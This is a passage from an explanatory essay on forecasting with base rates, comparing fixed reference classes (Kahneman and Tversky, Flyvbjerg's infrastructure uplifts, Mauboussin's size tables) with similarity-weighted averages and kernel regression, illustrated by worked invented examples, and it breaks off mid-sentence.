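# Similarity-weighted base rates and regression on case attributes as alternatives to fixed reference classes

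## Base rates and the choice of a reference class

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among past cases. A forecaster uses it as a starting forecast for a new case, called the target case, whose outcome is still unknown. If 30 of 100 past bridges went over budget, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the next bridge would give it a 30% chance of going over budget. The past cases counted make up the reference class. Each past case is either in the class or out of it, and all cases in the class count equally.

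The ordinary method of computing a base rate leaves open which past cases to count. A bridge project, for example, is also a public work, a steel structure and a project of a particular contractor, and the rate of overruns may differ in each of these classes. Forecasters can try to choose the class well, or they can avoid a hard boundary by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the target, fitting a regression on the recorded properties of the cases, or building a composite of past cases that matches the target.

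### The outside view in five steps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began their work on base rates by studying how people neglect them. *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* reported studies in which people, including sophisticated subjects, ranked outcomes by how well each fitted their impression of the case, with little regard for how common the outcomes were. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a remedy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency that appeared in print in 1979. The report distinguishes singular information, such as what a publisher knows about a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information, such as what he knows about the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

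Forecasting from the particulars and causes of the case at hand is called the inside view, and forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases is called the outside view. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, traces the term "inside view" to Kahneman and Lovallo in 1993. Plans based on the inside view tend to go wrong because planners discount mishaps that are each unlikely. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, at least one will happen in about 40% of projects. A forecaster who looks up how long such buildings usually take doesn't need to guess which mishap will happen.

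Kahneman and Tversky did not propose to throw the inside view away. Their procedure has five steps, which a publisher guessing the sales of a new book would take as follows. He picks a reference class whose distribution of outcomes he knows or can estimate. He then writes down that distribution, with its average (4,000 copies, say) and its spread. Third, he makes an intuitive estimate from everything particular to the book; suppose he likes it and says 12,000. Fourth, he judges how predictable sales are. If he thinks he could tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, then 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 is a crude approximation to the correlation between his predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means guesswork and 1 perfect foresight. In the last step he shrinks the gap between his estimate and the class average by that factor:

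4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A reference class gives a range of outcomes as well as an average. Under standard assumptions (linear prediction, normal distributions), the range for a single book is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the publisher's judgments and actual outcomes. At r = 0.6 the multiplier is 0.8, so a publisher with fairly good judgment narrows the range by only a fifth.

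The forecast depends on the reference class chosen in the first step. It can be written as 0.6 × 12,000 + 0.4 × 4,000 = 8,800 copies, where 0.6 is the correlation and the class average of 4,000 has a weight of one minus the correlation. If the publisher had chosen a class that averages 9,000 copies, the forecast would have been 10,800. The class average gets more weight when the outcome is less predictable, so the choice of class matters most in the fields where intuition is least accurate.

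Kahneman and Tversky offered sensible advice on choosing a reference class, but no rule. They compared three classes for forecasting the book's sales. The widest, such as all hard-cover novels, gives the best estimate of the distribution but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Books by the same author are the natural comparison, but the new book's sales could well fall outside the range of that author's earlier ones. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. They also suggested changing the quantity to be forecast. Development costs are hard to compare across technologies, but percentage cost overruns are easier to compare because the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. For a question with no direct record, such as England's share of the market in personalised urban transport in the year 2000, they would have started from England's share across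 many technologies at the time and adjusted for the trend.

This is sound advice, but following it requires knowing which cases are similar. Theising observes that the 1979 paper contains no instructions for building a reference class beyond the general rule to use similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky also described their procedure as a set of suggestions that nobody had yet evaluated systematically. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the procedure into a working routine for large construction projects.

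### The reference class problem

The problem of choosing a reference class long predates psychological research on base rates. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* that every individual has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Inspecting the individual does not reveal which class to use. In Venn's example, John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. If living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, the two classes lead to opposite conclusions about whether Smith should go.

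The statistics for Englishmen and for consumptives can both be true, and both apply to a consumptive Englishman in Madeira. Neither class contains the other, so he cannot simply prefer the more specific one. Both figures are consistent with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there or nearly all recovering. Venn granted that anyone forced to decide would suppose a man's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace, but he noted that this judgment relies on knowledge from outside the statistics. He recommended collecting separate figures for consumptive Englishmen, which works only if there are enough cases.

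Courts also have to choose reference classes. In December 1991, officers at New York's Kennedy airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. The estimate for the earlier trips was based on the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. It could instead have been based on all smugglers at that airport, or on Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would have been close to zero. Toll collectors are clearly the wrong class, but it is much harder to state a rule that excludes them and selects one of the others.

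The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class its name, proposed the best-known rule in 1949, which is to use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. The rule is clear when classes nest inside one another, like Englishmen within Europeans within humans, because one can keep narrowing the class until there is too little data. It doesn't help with Smith, an Englishman with consumption, because the class of Englishmen and the class of consumptives only overlap. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects, among other things, that classes have no single order of narrowness. He adds that "reliable" is vague, and how many cases are enough may depend on what the forecast is for.

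Philosophers had usually treated the reference class problem as a problem for frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek argues that it also affects the rival interpretations. The classical interpretation divides the possibilities into equally likely ones, and the probability depends on how they are divided. In the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on the evidence and the language used to state it. In the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, but any one set-up belongs to many kinds, so the probability depends on which kind is chosen. Subjectivists, for whom a probability is a person's degree of belief, avoid the problem if they require only coherence, but then they cannot say why one coherent forecaster should be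 trusted over another. If they also require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they must specify which frequencies. Hájek allows that some versions of each view avoid the problem, but holds that they do so only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, such as the chance of recovery given that the patient is consumptive, or the chance given that he is English. These are different quantities, so they don't conflict. But a forecaster still has to choose which condition to act on. Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains, and adopting a different theory of probability does not solve it.

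The reference class problem is somewhat easier for someone making many predictions. Venn imagined an insurance office that could charge Smith by either table and still break even over many customers, at least until the consumptives discovered which table was cheaper for them. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals, though they cannot solve it for any single individual. Someone forecasting one new technology has only a single case, as Smith does, so they cannot rely on errors averaging out across many predictions.

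### Few cases or unlike ones

Choosing the size of a reference class means trading off two errors. In a small class, chance strongly affects the frequency. With three past cases, it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and a different outcome in one case changes it by about 33 percentage points. This error shrinks slowly as cases accumulate, since halving it takes four times as many. If most cases in a large class differ from the target in ways relevant to the outcome, the frequency converges on the wrong value, and adding more cases of the same sort makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

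The two can be put on one scale. Let n be the number of cases, p the long-run rate in the class they come from, and q the long-run rate among cases just like the target. If the n cases are independent draws from the class, the expected squared error of the class frequency, as an estimate of q, is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)².

The first term is the error from chance, and the second is the error from the class being unlike the case. In an invented example with q = 80%, a broad class of 100 cases with p = 50% has a typical error (the square root of the sum) of about 30 percentage points, nearly all of it from unlikeness. A narrow class with p = 75% has a smaller typical error, 20 points, if it holds five cases, but a slightly larger one, 31 points, if it holds only two.

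Forecasters can't do this calculation in practice, because q is what they want to know. They have to judge unlikeness by something they can observe before the outcome is known. Theising, working with company sales, handles the other half of the trade-off by requiring a reference class to have at least 20 members, which is more than historians of technology can often find.

### Cases as points in a space

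Attributes are the recorded properties of a case that can be observed before its outcome is known. Coding a case means assigning it a value for each chosen attribute. Each coded case is then a point in an attribute space, with its attribute values as coordinates.

In this invented example, six past technologies have scores from 0 to 10 for installation cost and for breadth of use, meaning how many different purposes they serve. The outcome is the number of years until half of firms used the technology. The target is a new technology that scores 3 for cost and 7 for breadth, and the question is whether half of firms will use it within 20 years.

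| Technology | Installation cost | Breadth of use | Years until half of firms used it | Within 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 10 | yes |
| B | 3 | 6 | 15 | yes |
| C | 5 | 5 | 20 | yes |
| D | 6 | 7 | 22 | no |
| E | 8 | 3 | 35 | no |
| F | 9 | 2 | 40 | no |
| Target | 3 | 7 | unknown | ? |

Over all six technologies, the base rate is 3 in 6, or 50%. A forecaster who thinks breadth matters most might restrict the class to technologies with a breadth of 6 or more. That leaves A, B and D, with a base rate of 67%. One who thinks firms consider cost first might keep only those with a cost of 5 or less, which are A, B and C, with a base rate of 100%. The target belongs to all three classes, so the choice of class alone can move the forecast from 50% to 100%.

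This is the same problem as in the Madeira example, because the classes of broad and cheap technologies overlap but neither contains the other. Venn's remedy is to count technologies that are both broad and cheap separately, which leaves only A and B. Both succeeded, but a base rate of 100% from two cases deserves very little trust. Even the three successes among the cheap technologies are weak evidence, since a fair coin has a one in eight chance of landing heads three times in a row. A class limited to technologies that score exactly 3 and 7 contains no cases.

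With this much freedom a forecaster can get the answer he came for. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a forum post whose author offered a $100 bounty for a solution, makes the complaint that one can almost always select a class to produce the wanted result, and asks how anyone is to quantify similarity. (The rival classes that people propose for advanced AI invite the same complaint.)

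In attribute space, the similarity of two cases can be measured literally, as how close together they are. A distance metric combines the differences in their attributes into one number for how far apart they are. The familiar one is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Technology C differs from the target by 2 on cost and by 2 on breadth, so its distance is √(4 + 4), or about 2.8. By the same rule, B is at 1.0, A at 1.4, D at 3.0, E at 6.4 and F at 7.8. The three nearest cases are B, A and C, all of which took 20 years or less.

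The apparent support for the class of cheap technologies depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead add up the absolute differences in the attributes (the city-block distance), C is 4 away and D is 3 away. The three nearest are then B, A and D, and the rate among them is back to 67%. Measuring distance makes the judgement of similarity explicit, so others can inspect it and try alternatives, which is an improvement over an unexplained list of cases. But we still have to use judgement to choose the attributes and metric.

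Measuring how close past cases are to a new one is useful only if closeness is related to the outcome. Theising states the two assumptions this requires. The distribution of outcomes must vary smoothly with the attributes, so that cases with similar attributes have similar prospects. The relation must also hold over time, so that cost, for example, still affects adoption as it did in the past. If either assumption fails, even a past case with identical attributes can be a poor guide.

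A class boundary can also separate cases that are almost equally far from the target. The limit of 5 on cost includes C but excludes D, although they differ by only one point on cost and their straight-line distances from the target are almost equal. Theising finds the same fault in a scheme by Mauboussin and Callahan, who forecast a company's sales growth from the growth of other companies in the same tenth of the size distribution, with a separate class for the top hundredth. A company just below the line between two tenths is compared with companies at the far end of its own tenth but not with those just above the line. Theising instead proposes drawing a new class around each target. This keeps the target away from the edge of its class, but the last case included still counts in full and the next one is ignored.

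A forecaster can accept the boundary to keep the method simple, and set the rule for drawing it before anyone looks at the outcomes. Another option is to include every past case and give it a similarity weight that falls with its distance from the target. C and D would then differ slightly in weight, whereas a boundary counts one fully and excludes the other. The forecaster can also use regression on all six cases to estimate how the years to adoption change with cost and breadth, and take the forecast from the fitted relation at a cost of 3 and a breadth of 7. A fourth option is to build a synthetic control, a weighted combination of past technologies whose combined cost and breadth are as close as possible to 3 and 7. The forecast is then the average of those technologies' years to adoption, calculated with the same weights.

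## The case for keeping fixed classes

Britain has required forecasts from fixed reference classes for its large public projects since 2003, and several other European countries have followed. The method, which Flyvbjerg calls reference class forecasting, is his practical version of the outside view. He notes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005. Its defenders value it partly because it leaves little to the discretion of the people who want the project built.

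### From class to budget in Hong Kong

Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, reduce Kahneman and Tversky's five steps to three, leaving out the intuitive estimate and its adjustment toward the class average. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out how the outcome varied across the class, and reads the forecast for the new project off that distribution. The forecaster assumes the new project will do no better or worse than the past ones unless there is strong evidence to the contrary, because adjustments can reintroduce the bias that the method is meant to remove.

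The Hong Kong government commissioned the study in 2012. The researchers first took the 25 most recently completed road projects costing more than HK$100 million, a threshold they agreed with the Highways Department. They stopped at 25 because retrieving estimates from the archives was slow. They then dropped projects that had started before 1993, when the government changed how it set contingencies (money held back for things that go wrong). That left 18 projects with a usable cost estimate from Category C, the stage at which the government broadly accepts a project.

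In the second step they calculated each project's overrun as the actual cost minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, at constant prices and excluding contingencies. Costs for the 18 projects ranged from 52% under the estimate to 68% over it, and averaged 11% over.

The third step turns the distribution into an uplift, the percentage to add to a new estimate so that the risk of an overrun falls to a level the government accepts. At Category C, a government that accepts a 50% risk adds 13%, and one that accepts only a 20% risk adds 44%. A road estimated at HK$500 million would get a budget of HK$565 million or HK$720 million, respectively. An agency with many projects can accept a 50% risk, since savings on some roads offset overruns on others. Agencies usually want more certainty for a single large project.

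The researchers repeated the exercise for completion times and for two later stages, Category B (when the government earmarks resources) and Category A (when the project is ready for tender).

| Stage of the estimate | Cost uplift, 50% risk | Cost uplift, 20% risk | Time uplift, 50% risk | Time uplift, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category C | +13% | +44% | +26% | +75% |
| Category B | +7% | +34% | +22% | +53% |
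| Category A | −1% | +14% | +8% | +26% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the class by removing each of the 18 projects in turn, recalculating the uplifts from the other 17, and checking whether they would have covered the removed project's overrun. The uplift for a 50% risk covered 9 of the 18, and the uplift for a 20% risk covered 14. They conclude that the class is robust, but the test could hardly have failed. Removing a project with a low overrun raises the median of the rest, and removing one with a high overrun lowers it, so the 50% uplift would cover exactly 9 of any 18 projects with different overruns. For similar reasons, the 20% uplift could only have covered 13 or 14. A class of badly chosen projects would therefore have passed too. A real test needs projects that finish after the class has been fixed.

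Eighteen cases also give only a rough estimate of the high uplift, the overrun that one project in five exceeds. If the cases are independent draws from a stable population, a 93% confidence interval for it runs from 31% to 68%. The study's benchmark is much larger, with 863 road projects in 34 countries, but few of them were built under Hong Kong's procedures. The benchmark's average overrun of 20% was not statistically significantly different from Hong Kong's, although overruns were significantly more frequent in the benchmark.

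### What a named class protects against

A named class is easy to audit. Anyone with the Highways Department's files can check whether a project was a road, what it cost and when it started. A critic who suspects somebody left out an embarrassing project can look for it. A similarity weight of 0.3 is harder to dispute, because the critic has to recode both cases and then argue about the metric.

A fixed class also makes it harder for planners to argue that their project is special. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the method's first practical use, on a proposed Edinburgh tram line in 2004. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about 25% for contingencies and optimism. A class of 46 rail projects, screened for comparable regulation and contracts, gave estimates of £357 million with a 50% risk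 of overrun and £400 million with a 20% risk. The uplift from the class did not depend on any reasons, even good ones, that the promoters had for expecting their tram to do better than other projects.

A fixed class also keeps the whole distribution of outcomes. Hong Kong's average overrun was 11%, but an official who had to stay within budget needed to add 44%, based on the distribution. This is an advantage over methods that return a single figure, but not over similarity weighting, since weighted cases also have a distribution.

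In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 papers, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) count the method's small number of parameters among its strengths. In Hong Kong, the main choices were the type of project, the size threshold, the start date and the accepted risk. Someone who weights cases by similarity has to choose the attributes, the distance metric and the bandwidth, and each choice is another chance to steer the forecast.

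But a forecaster can steer an estimate with only a few settings, as the six invented technologies showed. Even the Hong Kong researchers dropped the pre-1993 projects after looking at how overruns had changed over time. The new rules on contingencies gave them an independent reason to do so, but another forecaster could find an independent reason for a more convenient cutoff.

The main limit on tuning is that someone other than the promoter draws the classes, in advance and for many projects at once. The British transport department did this in 2004. At a 50% risk of overrun, its uplift was 15% for roads and 40% for rail, and promoters had to use the figure for their type of project. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) revised the data behind the classes. This part of the defence is much weaker for a forecaster who draws a class for one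 new technology, because no department sets the class for him.

Promoters still control the base estimate, which the uplift multiplies. A promoter who expects a 40% uplift and wants a total of £100 million can submit an estimate of £71 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this, and recommend that one team make the estimate and a separate team apply the uplift.

The method's founders disagreed about how well it works against deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman thought it would help there too, provided an independent agency did the checking, because the forecast rests on what past projects actually cost. By 2009 Flyvbjerg and colleagues also claimed that it helped against both honest and dishonest optimism. Kahneman's argument is right about past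 costs, which a promoter cannot change, but it does not cover the new estimate.

### Whether overruns fell

Kahneman gave his view in correspondence with the planning researcher Jung Eun Park. Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (2021) compared 39 British transport projects approved after the 2003 rule with 50 earlier public projects from a Treasury review. The average overrun was 38% before the rule and 5% after it. The paper also covered 68 American transport projects, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. This method runs a model of a project's risks many times with random inputs. British budgets were set so that half of the projects were expected to stay within them, and 62% did. American budgets were set so that 70% were expected to, but only 53% did.

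These are good results for the forecasts, but they are only weak evidence on whether building got cheaper. The budgets in Park's data include contingencies, so a larger allowance lowers the measured overrun even if the project costs the same. A road that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million and 5% over a budget of £131 million. Realistic budgets are still useful, because governments use them to choose between projects.

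The comparison has other weaknesses. The British government no longer holds the records of the earlier projects, so Park had to rely on the Treasury's published averages, and the data leave out cancelled projects. Changed incentives could also have reduced overruns without a reference class, because, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the transport department expected local authorities to pay at least half of any cost increase after approval. And although the uplift corrected the average, individual British projects remained hard to predict, with results from 58% under budget to 176% over.

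The wider literature is mostly favourable. In most of the comparisons reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues, reference classes beat conventional estimates, but many of these comparisons rest on a single project or a narrow set. Themsen followed a Danish megaproject for years and found no improvement in its cost estimates. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent need for the method in Iceland, where the road agency's forecasts were already fairly accurate. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and concluded that reference classes would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. According to the review, it is still unclear whether projects stay within their uplifted budgets, since a bigger budget may invite more spending. In Hong Kong, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no strong evidence of such spending.

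### Company sales in eleven size classes

Investors can use the same method to check a company's growth plans. In *The Base Rate Book*, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) used sales records from 1950 to 2015 for the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value. They sorted the companies into ten groups by the previous year's sales and added an eleventh class, inside the top group, for companies with sales above $50 billion. For each class they tabulated growth after inflation over one, three, five and ten years, which makes 44 distributions. A reader needs only the company's sales to find the right table.

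In February 2015, Elon Musk hoped to increase Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from a base of about $6 billion. In the reference class of companies with sales between $4.5 billion and $7 billion, the fastest ten-year growth on record was between 30% and 35% a year, which 0.2% of cases achieved. These data include only companies that survived the ten years, but they still put the burden of proof on anyone who believes Tesla could meet its target.

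Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that an earlier edition, which sorted S&P 1500 companies in much the same way, gave no theoretical reason for its size classes and did not test them on past data. They ran such a backtest themselves. Median three-year growth falls from 11.7% a year in the smallest class to 2.2% in the top group, which is a reason to take size into account but doesn't show where to put the boundaries.

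### The cost of a boundary

A company with sales of $320 million belongs to the smallest class, in which 11.3% of companies grew by more than 45% a year for three years. With sales of $330 million it would belong to the next class, in which 2.9% did. Its prospects surely don't fall by three quarters when its sales rise by 3%. The smallest class starts at zero sales, and the tiny companies in it probably account for much of the rapid growth. Theising and colleagues show that boundaries drawn by a clustering algorithm have the same fault.

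The choice of project type can also change a cost estimate by tens of millions of pounds. A tram has rails like a railway and runs along streets like a bus. The Edinburgh line counted as rail, so a 40% uplift raised its estimate from £255 million to £357 million. If the department had counted it as a road, the 15% uplift would have given £293 million.

A fixed class counts every member equally, though Mauboussin and colleagues concede that some members are more informative than others. About 60% of mergers and acquisitions have failed to create value for the buyer, but deals paid for in cash tend to do better than deals paid for in shares. A buyer paying cash who uses the 60% figure gives share deals as much weight as cash deals. A fixed class also ignores every attribute outside its definition, so a $6 billion company whose sales have doubled in two years gets the same forecast as one whose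 sales are shrinking.

These drawbacks are small when neighbouring classes have similar outcomes. Moving from just under to just over $7 billion in sales lowers the median three-year growth rate from 4.4% to 3.7% a year, while growth rates within each class have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The choice between the two tables would affect few decisions.

Fixed classes also lose little accuracy when the attributes they ignore would not have improved the forecast. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, tried many variables for predicting companies' long-term earnings growth and found little predictability.

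When the record is short, splitting a class by even a useful attribute can make the estimate worse. Take a class of 18 cases in which about half had the outcome. The typical error from chance is 12 percentage points, and splitting the class in two raises it to 17. Even if the smaller class matched the target perfectly, the split would reduce the typical error only if the target's true rate differed from that of the whole class by more than 12 points. Cantarelli and colleagues report that Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found this trade-off in 52 real projects, where matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but the shrinking classes made the results less reliable.

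Fixed classes also suit infrastructure because the uplift is applied to an engineer's estimate, which already accounts for the length of the road, the tunnels and the price of land. The class only has to supply the usual error in such estimates, so it can ignore most of the project's attributes without losing them from the forecast. A forecaster predicting how many years firms will take to adopt a new technology rarely has such an estimate to start from, so defining the class by breadth of use alone leaves installation cost out of the forecast.

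## The case for weighting past cases by similarity

*On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes defining probability by weighting past cases according to their similarity to the target when no two cases are exact repeats. Its main example is Mary, who is considering an operation and asks her physician how likely it is to succeed. The physician has records of many earlier patients, but they differ from Mary in age, weight and blood pressure, and other surgeons treated them in other hospitals. The physician could change the answer by choosing which patients to count.

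Gilboa and his co-authors would count all of them and give each patient a weight that depends on how similar he or she is to Mary:

probability of success = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the operation on patient i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and sᵢ is that patient's similarity weight, a positive number. The probability is the total weight of the successes divided by the total weight of all the patients.

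At one extreme, every patient has the same weight, and the formula gives the overall success rate, which ignores everything known about Mary. At the other, patients who match Mary on every attribute have a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and the formula gives the success rate among exact matches. There may be only a handful of these, or none. The six invented technologies have an overall rate of 50% and no exact matches for the target. A fixed reference class is another special case, with a weight of 1 for cases in the class and 0 for all others.

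A simple count also depends on judgements of similarity, though it may look less subjective than the formula. Someone estimating the chance that his car will be stolen counts thefts of similar cars from similar streets, although no two cars or streets are the same. Even two tosses of one coin happen at different times. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that coins, cars and patients differ only in how alike the cases are, and that anyone who computes an ordinary frequency has already judged the cases similar enough to count equally. They are right, but this doesn't show that people can grade similarity accurately enough for finer distinctions to improve their estimates.

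### Weighting the six technologies

The weights need a rule that turns distance into similarity. A common choice is e^(−distance), which gives a weight of 1 to a case identical to the target and cuts the weight by 63% for each further unit of distance. With straight-line distance, the six technologies get these weights:

| Technology | Distance from target | Weight | Share of total weight | Years until half of firms used it | Within 20 years? |
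|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 0.243 | 34% | 10 | yes |
| B | 1.00 | 0.368 | 51% | 15 | yes |
| C | 2.83 | 0.059 | 8% | 20 | yes |
| D | 3.00 | 0.050 | 7% | 22 | no |
| E | 6.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 35 | no |
| F | 7.81 | 0.0004 | 0.1% | 40 | no |

The weights add up to 0.722, and the three technologies that reached half of firms within 20 years account for 0.670 of that. The similarity-weighted base rate is therefore 0.670/0.722, or 93%. The same weights give a mean of 14.3 years until half of firms use the new technology, compared with an unweighted mean of 23.7 years.

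Weighting by similarity makes the forecast less sensitive to small coding errors because it draws no boundary between C and D. If a second researcher gives D a cost of 5 instead of 6, the class of cheap technologies gains a failure and its rate falls from 100% to 75%. The weighted rate falls from 93% to 83%, which is still a large change for one point on one attribute.

The forecast is so sensitive because it depends almost entirely on A and B, which hold 85% of the weight. The effective number of cases measures this concentration. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 0.722²/0.200, or 2.6. An average over these six weighted technologies is about as vulnerable to chance as an average over 2.6 equally weighted ones, so the 93% forecast should be reported with its effective number of cases. That number can replace n in the earlier formula for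 the error from chance, p(1 − p)/n. If 70% of technologies like the target succeed in the long run, a rate based on 2.6 effective cases will typically miss that figure by 28 percentage points. Theising's minimum of 20 members for a reference class would rule this forecast out if it were applied to effective cases.

### The two doctors

Many formulas would give a result between the overall rate and the exact-match rate. Gilboa and his co-authors defend theirs with a principle they call the combination axiom. Mary's physician tells her that the operation is more likely to succeed than fail. She asks for a second opinion from a doctor who has worked for years in a different hospital. He reasons the same way from different patients and also thinks success is more likely. Should Mary now ask the two doctors to pool their records and think again?

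One axiom used to justify similarity weighting holds that a conclusion supported by each of two separate records is also supported by the two together. The argument for it is that it seems natural, since people generally feel reassured when experts agree.

The similarity-weighted formula satisfies the axiom as long as the weights stay fixed. Suppose the first doctor's patients have a total weight of 10, with 6 belonging to successes, so he estimates 60%. The second doctor's patients have a total weight of 30, with 21 belonging to successes, so he estimates 70%. Pooling their records gives 27/40, or 67.5%. The pooled estimate must lie between the two separate ones, and it is closer to 70% because the second doctor's patients have more total weight.

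It is more surprising that the argument also runs in the other direction. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, consider a forecaster who assigns probabilities to three or more outcomes, such as recovery, no change and death, for every record she might be given. They impose two axioms:

- Under invariance, the order of the cases in the record makes no difference. A forecaster who thinks recent cases matter more can include the date as an attribute.
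- Under concatenation, their version of the combination axiom, the probabilities from a joined record are a mixture of the probabilities from its two parts, with some positive share for each part.

They prove that, unless all the forecaster's possible beliefs lie on a single line, she satisfies both axioms only if her probabilities are a weighted average of the probabilities contributed by each past case. Each case has a positive weight that doesn't depend on which other cases are in the record. Her beliefs determine these weights except for their common scale. The formula above follows if we also assume that an outcome that never occurred in the record gets a probability of zero, and that swapping the names of two outcomes throughout the record swaps their probabilities.

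The proof works by finding where lines between beliefs cross, so it fails when there are only two outcomes, because all beliefs then lie on one line. In *Empirical Similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006) cover forecasts of a single number, including the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They start from a forecaster's ranking of possible values by likelihood. They require the combination axiom, two technical conditions on the ranking, and simple averaging whenever all past cases have the same attributes. These requirements also lead to similarity-weighted averages.

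Both results give the formula a firmer basis than intuition, but they leave the choice of weights almost entirely open. Billot and colleagues note that their similarity function need not have any particular properties, not even symmetry, so A could be very similar to B while B is only slightly similar to A. A forecaster who gave the most weight to the patients least like Mary would also satisfy the axioms. Billot and colleagues compare their result with the axioms of Bayesian statistics, which specify how to use a prior belief but not which one to hold.

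They also warn against using the formula on very small records. With a single past case, it assigns a probability of 100% to whatever happened in that case, whether or not the case resembles the target. They intend it for large records that contain too few exact matches.

### Kernels, neighbours and bandwidth

Statisticians already knew the formula from Nadaraya and Watson, who independently proposed it in 1964 to estimate an unknown curve from scattered points. They estimated the curve's height at a given point by averaging the heights of the observed points, with more weight on nearby ones. Statisticians call the weighting function a kernel and the method kernel regression. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011) states that the two formulas are mathematically equivalent, so the axioms also provide a justification for kernel regression.

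The two traditions interpret the weights differently. In kernel regression, the weights are only a tool for estimating a real relation between attributes and outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues also consider situations in which the weighted averaging itself produces the outcomes. For example, house sellers may set their prices by looking at what similar houses sold for. It then makes sense to ask how much weight sellers give to floor area, and to test whether that weight is zero. For a forecaster predicting the adoption of a technology, the weights would usually be only an estimation tool, unless firms decide whether to adopt it by comparing it with earlier technologies.

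In the simpler k-nearest-neighbours method, the forecaster picks a number k, gives the k closest cases equal weight and ignores the rest. For the new technology, k = 3 selects B, A and C and gives a rate of 100%, while k = 4 adds D and gives 75%. The method always uses k cases, even where the record is sparse, but it brings back a hard boundary between the cases that count and those that don't.

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers such as Roger Schank developed case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. Psychologists studying how people sort objects into categories arrived at nearly the same formula as the one used above. Argenziano and Gilboa (2019) report in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* that experiments strongly suggest people's sense of similarity falls exponentially with distance, as the weights in that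 formula do. They consider it promising that psychology and statistics reached similar models separately. The agreement supports the formula as a description of how people think, but it is weaker evidence that the formula's forecasts are accurate, because people could share a method that works for everyday categories and fails for rare events.

All these methods need a setting for how far away a case can be and still count. For exponential weights this is the bandwidth, and the weight becomes e^(−distance/bandwidth). The calculation for the six technologies used a bandwidth of 1. Other bandwidths give different forecasts from the same cases and the same distances:

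| Bandwidth | Chance of half of firms within 20 years | Mean years | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 13.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 93% | 14.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 76% | 17.5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 59% | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 23.7 | 6 |

Choosing a bandwidth involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a fixed class. A narrow bandwidth leaves few effective cases, which increases the error from chance (variance). Widening it reduces that error but lets in technologies such as E and F, which increases the error from unlike cases (bias).

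The best bandwidth depends on the size of the record. Gilboa and colleagues argue that forecasters should include cases that differ from the target because exact matches are scarce. If a hospital had thousands of patients just like Mary, the physician should use only those. In their 2011 paper, they imagine copying every case in a record many times. The weights that best explain the enlarged record are then zero for all cases except exact matches. Similarity weighting is therefore most useful for records of intermediate size, with too few exact matches but enough near ones.

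### Estimating the weights from the record

So far, a point of installation cost has counted the same as a point of breadth of use. There is no good reason for that, and the choice could be as subjective as the choice of a class. Gilboa and his co-authors propose to estimate the importance of each attribute from the past cases themselves. They give each attribute its own weight and measure distance as

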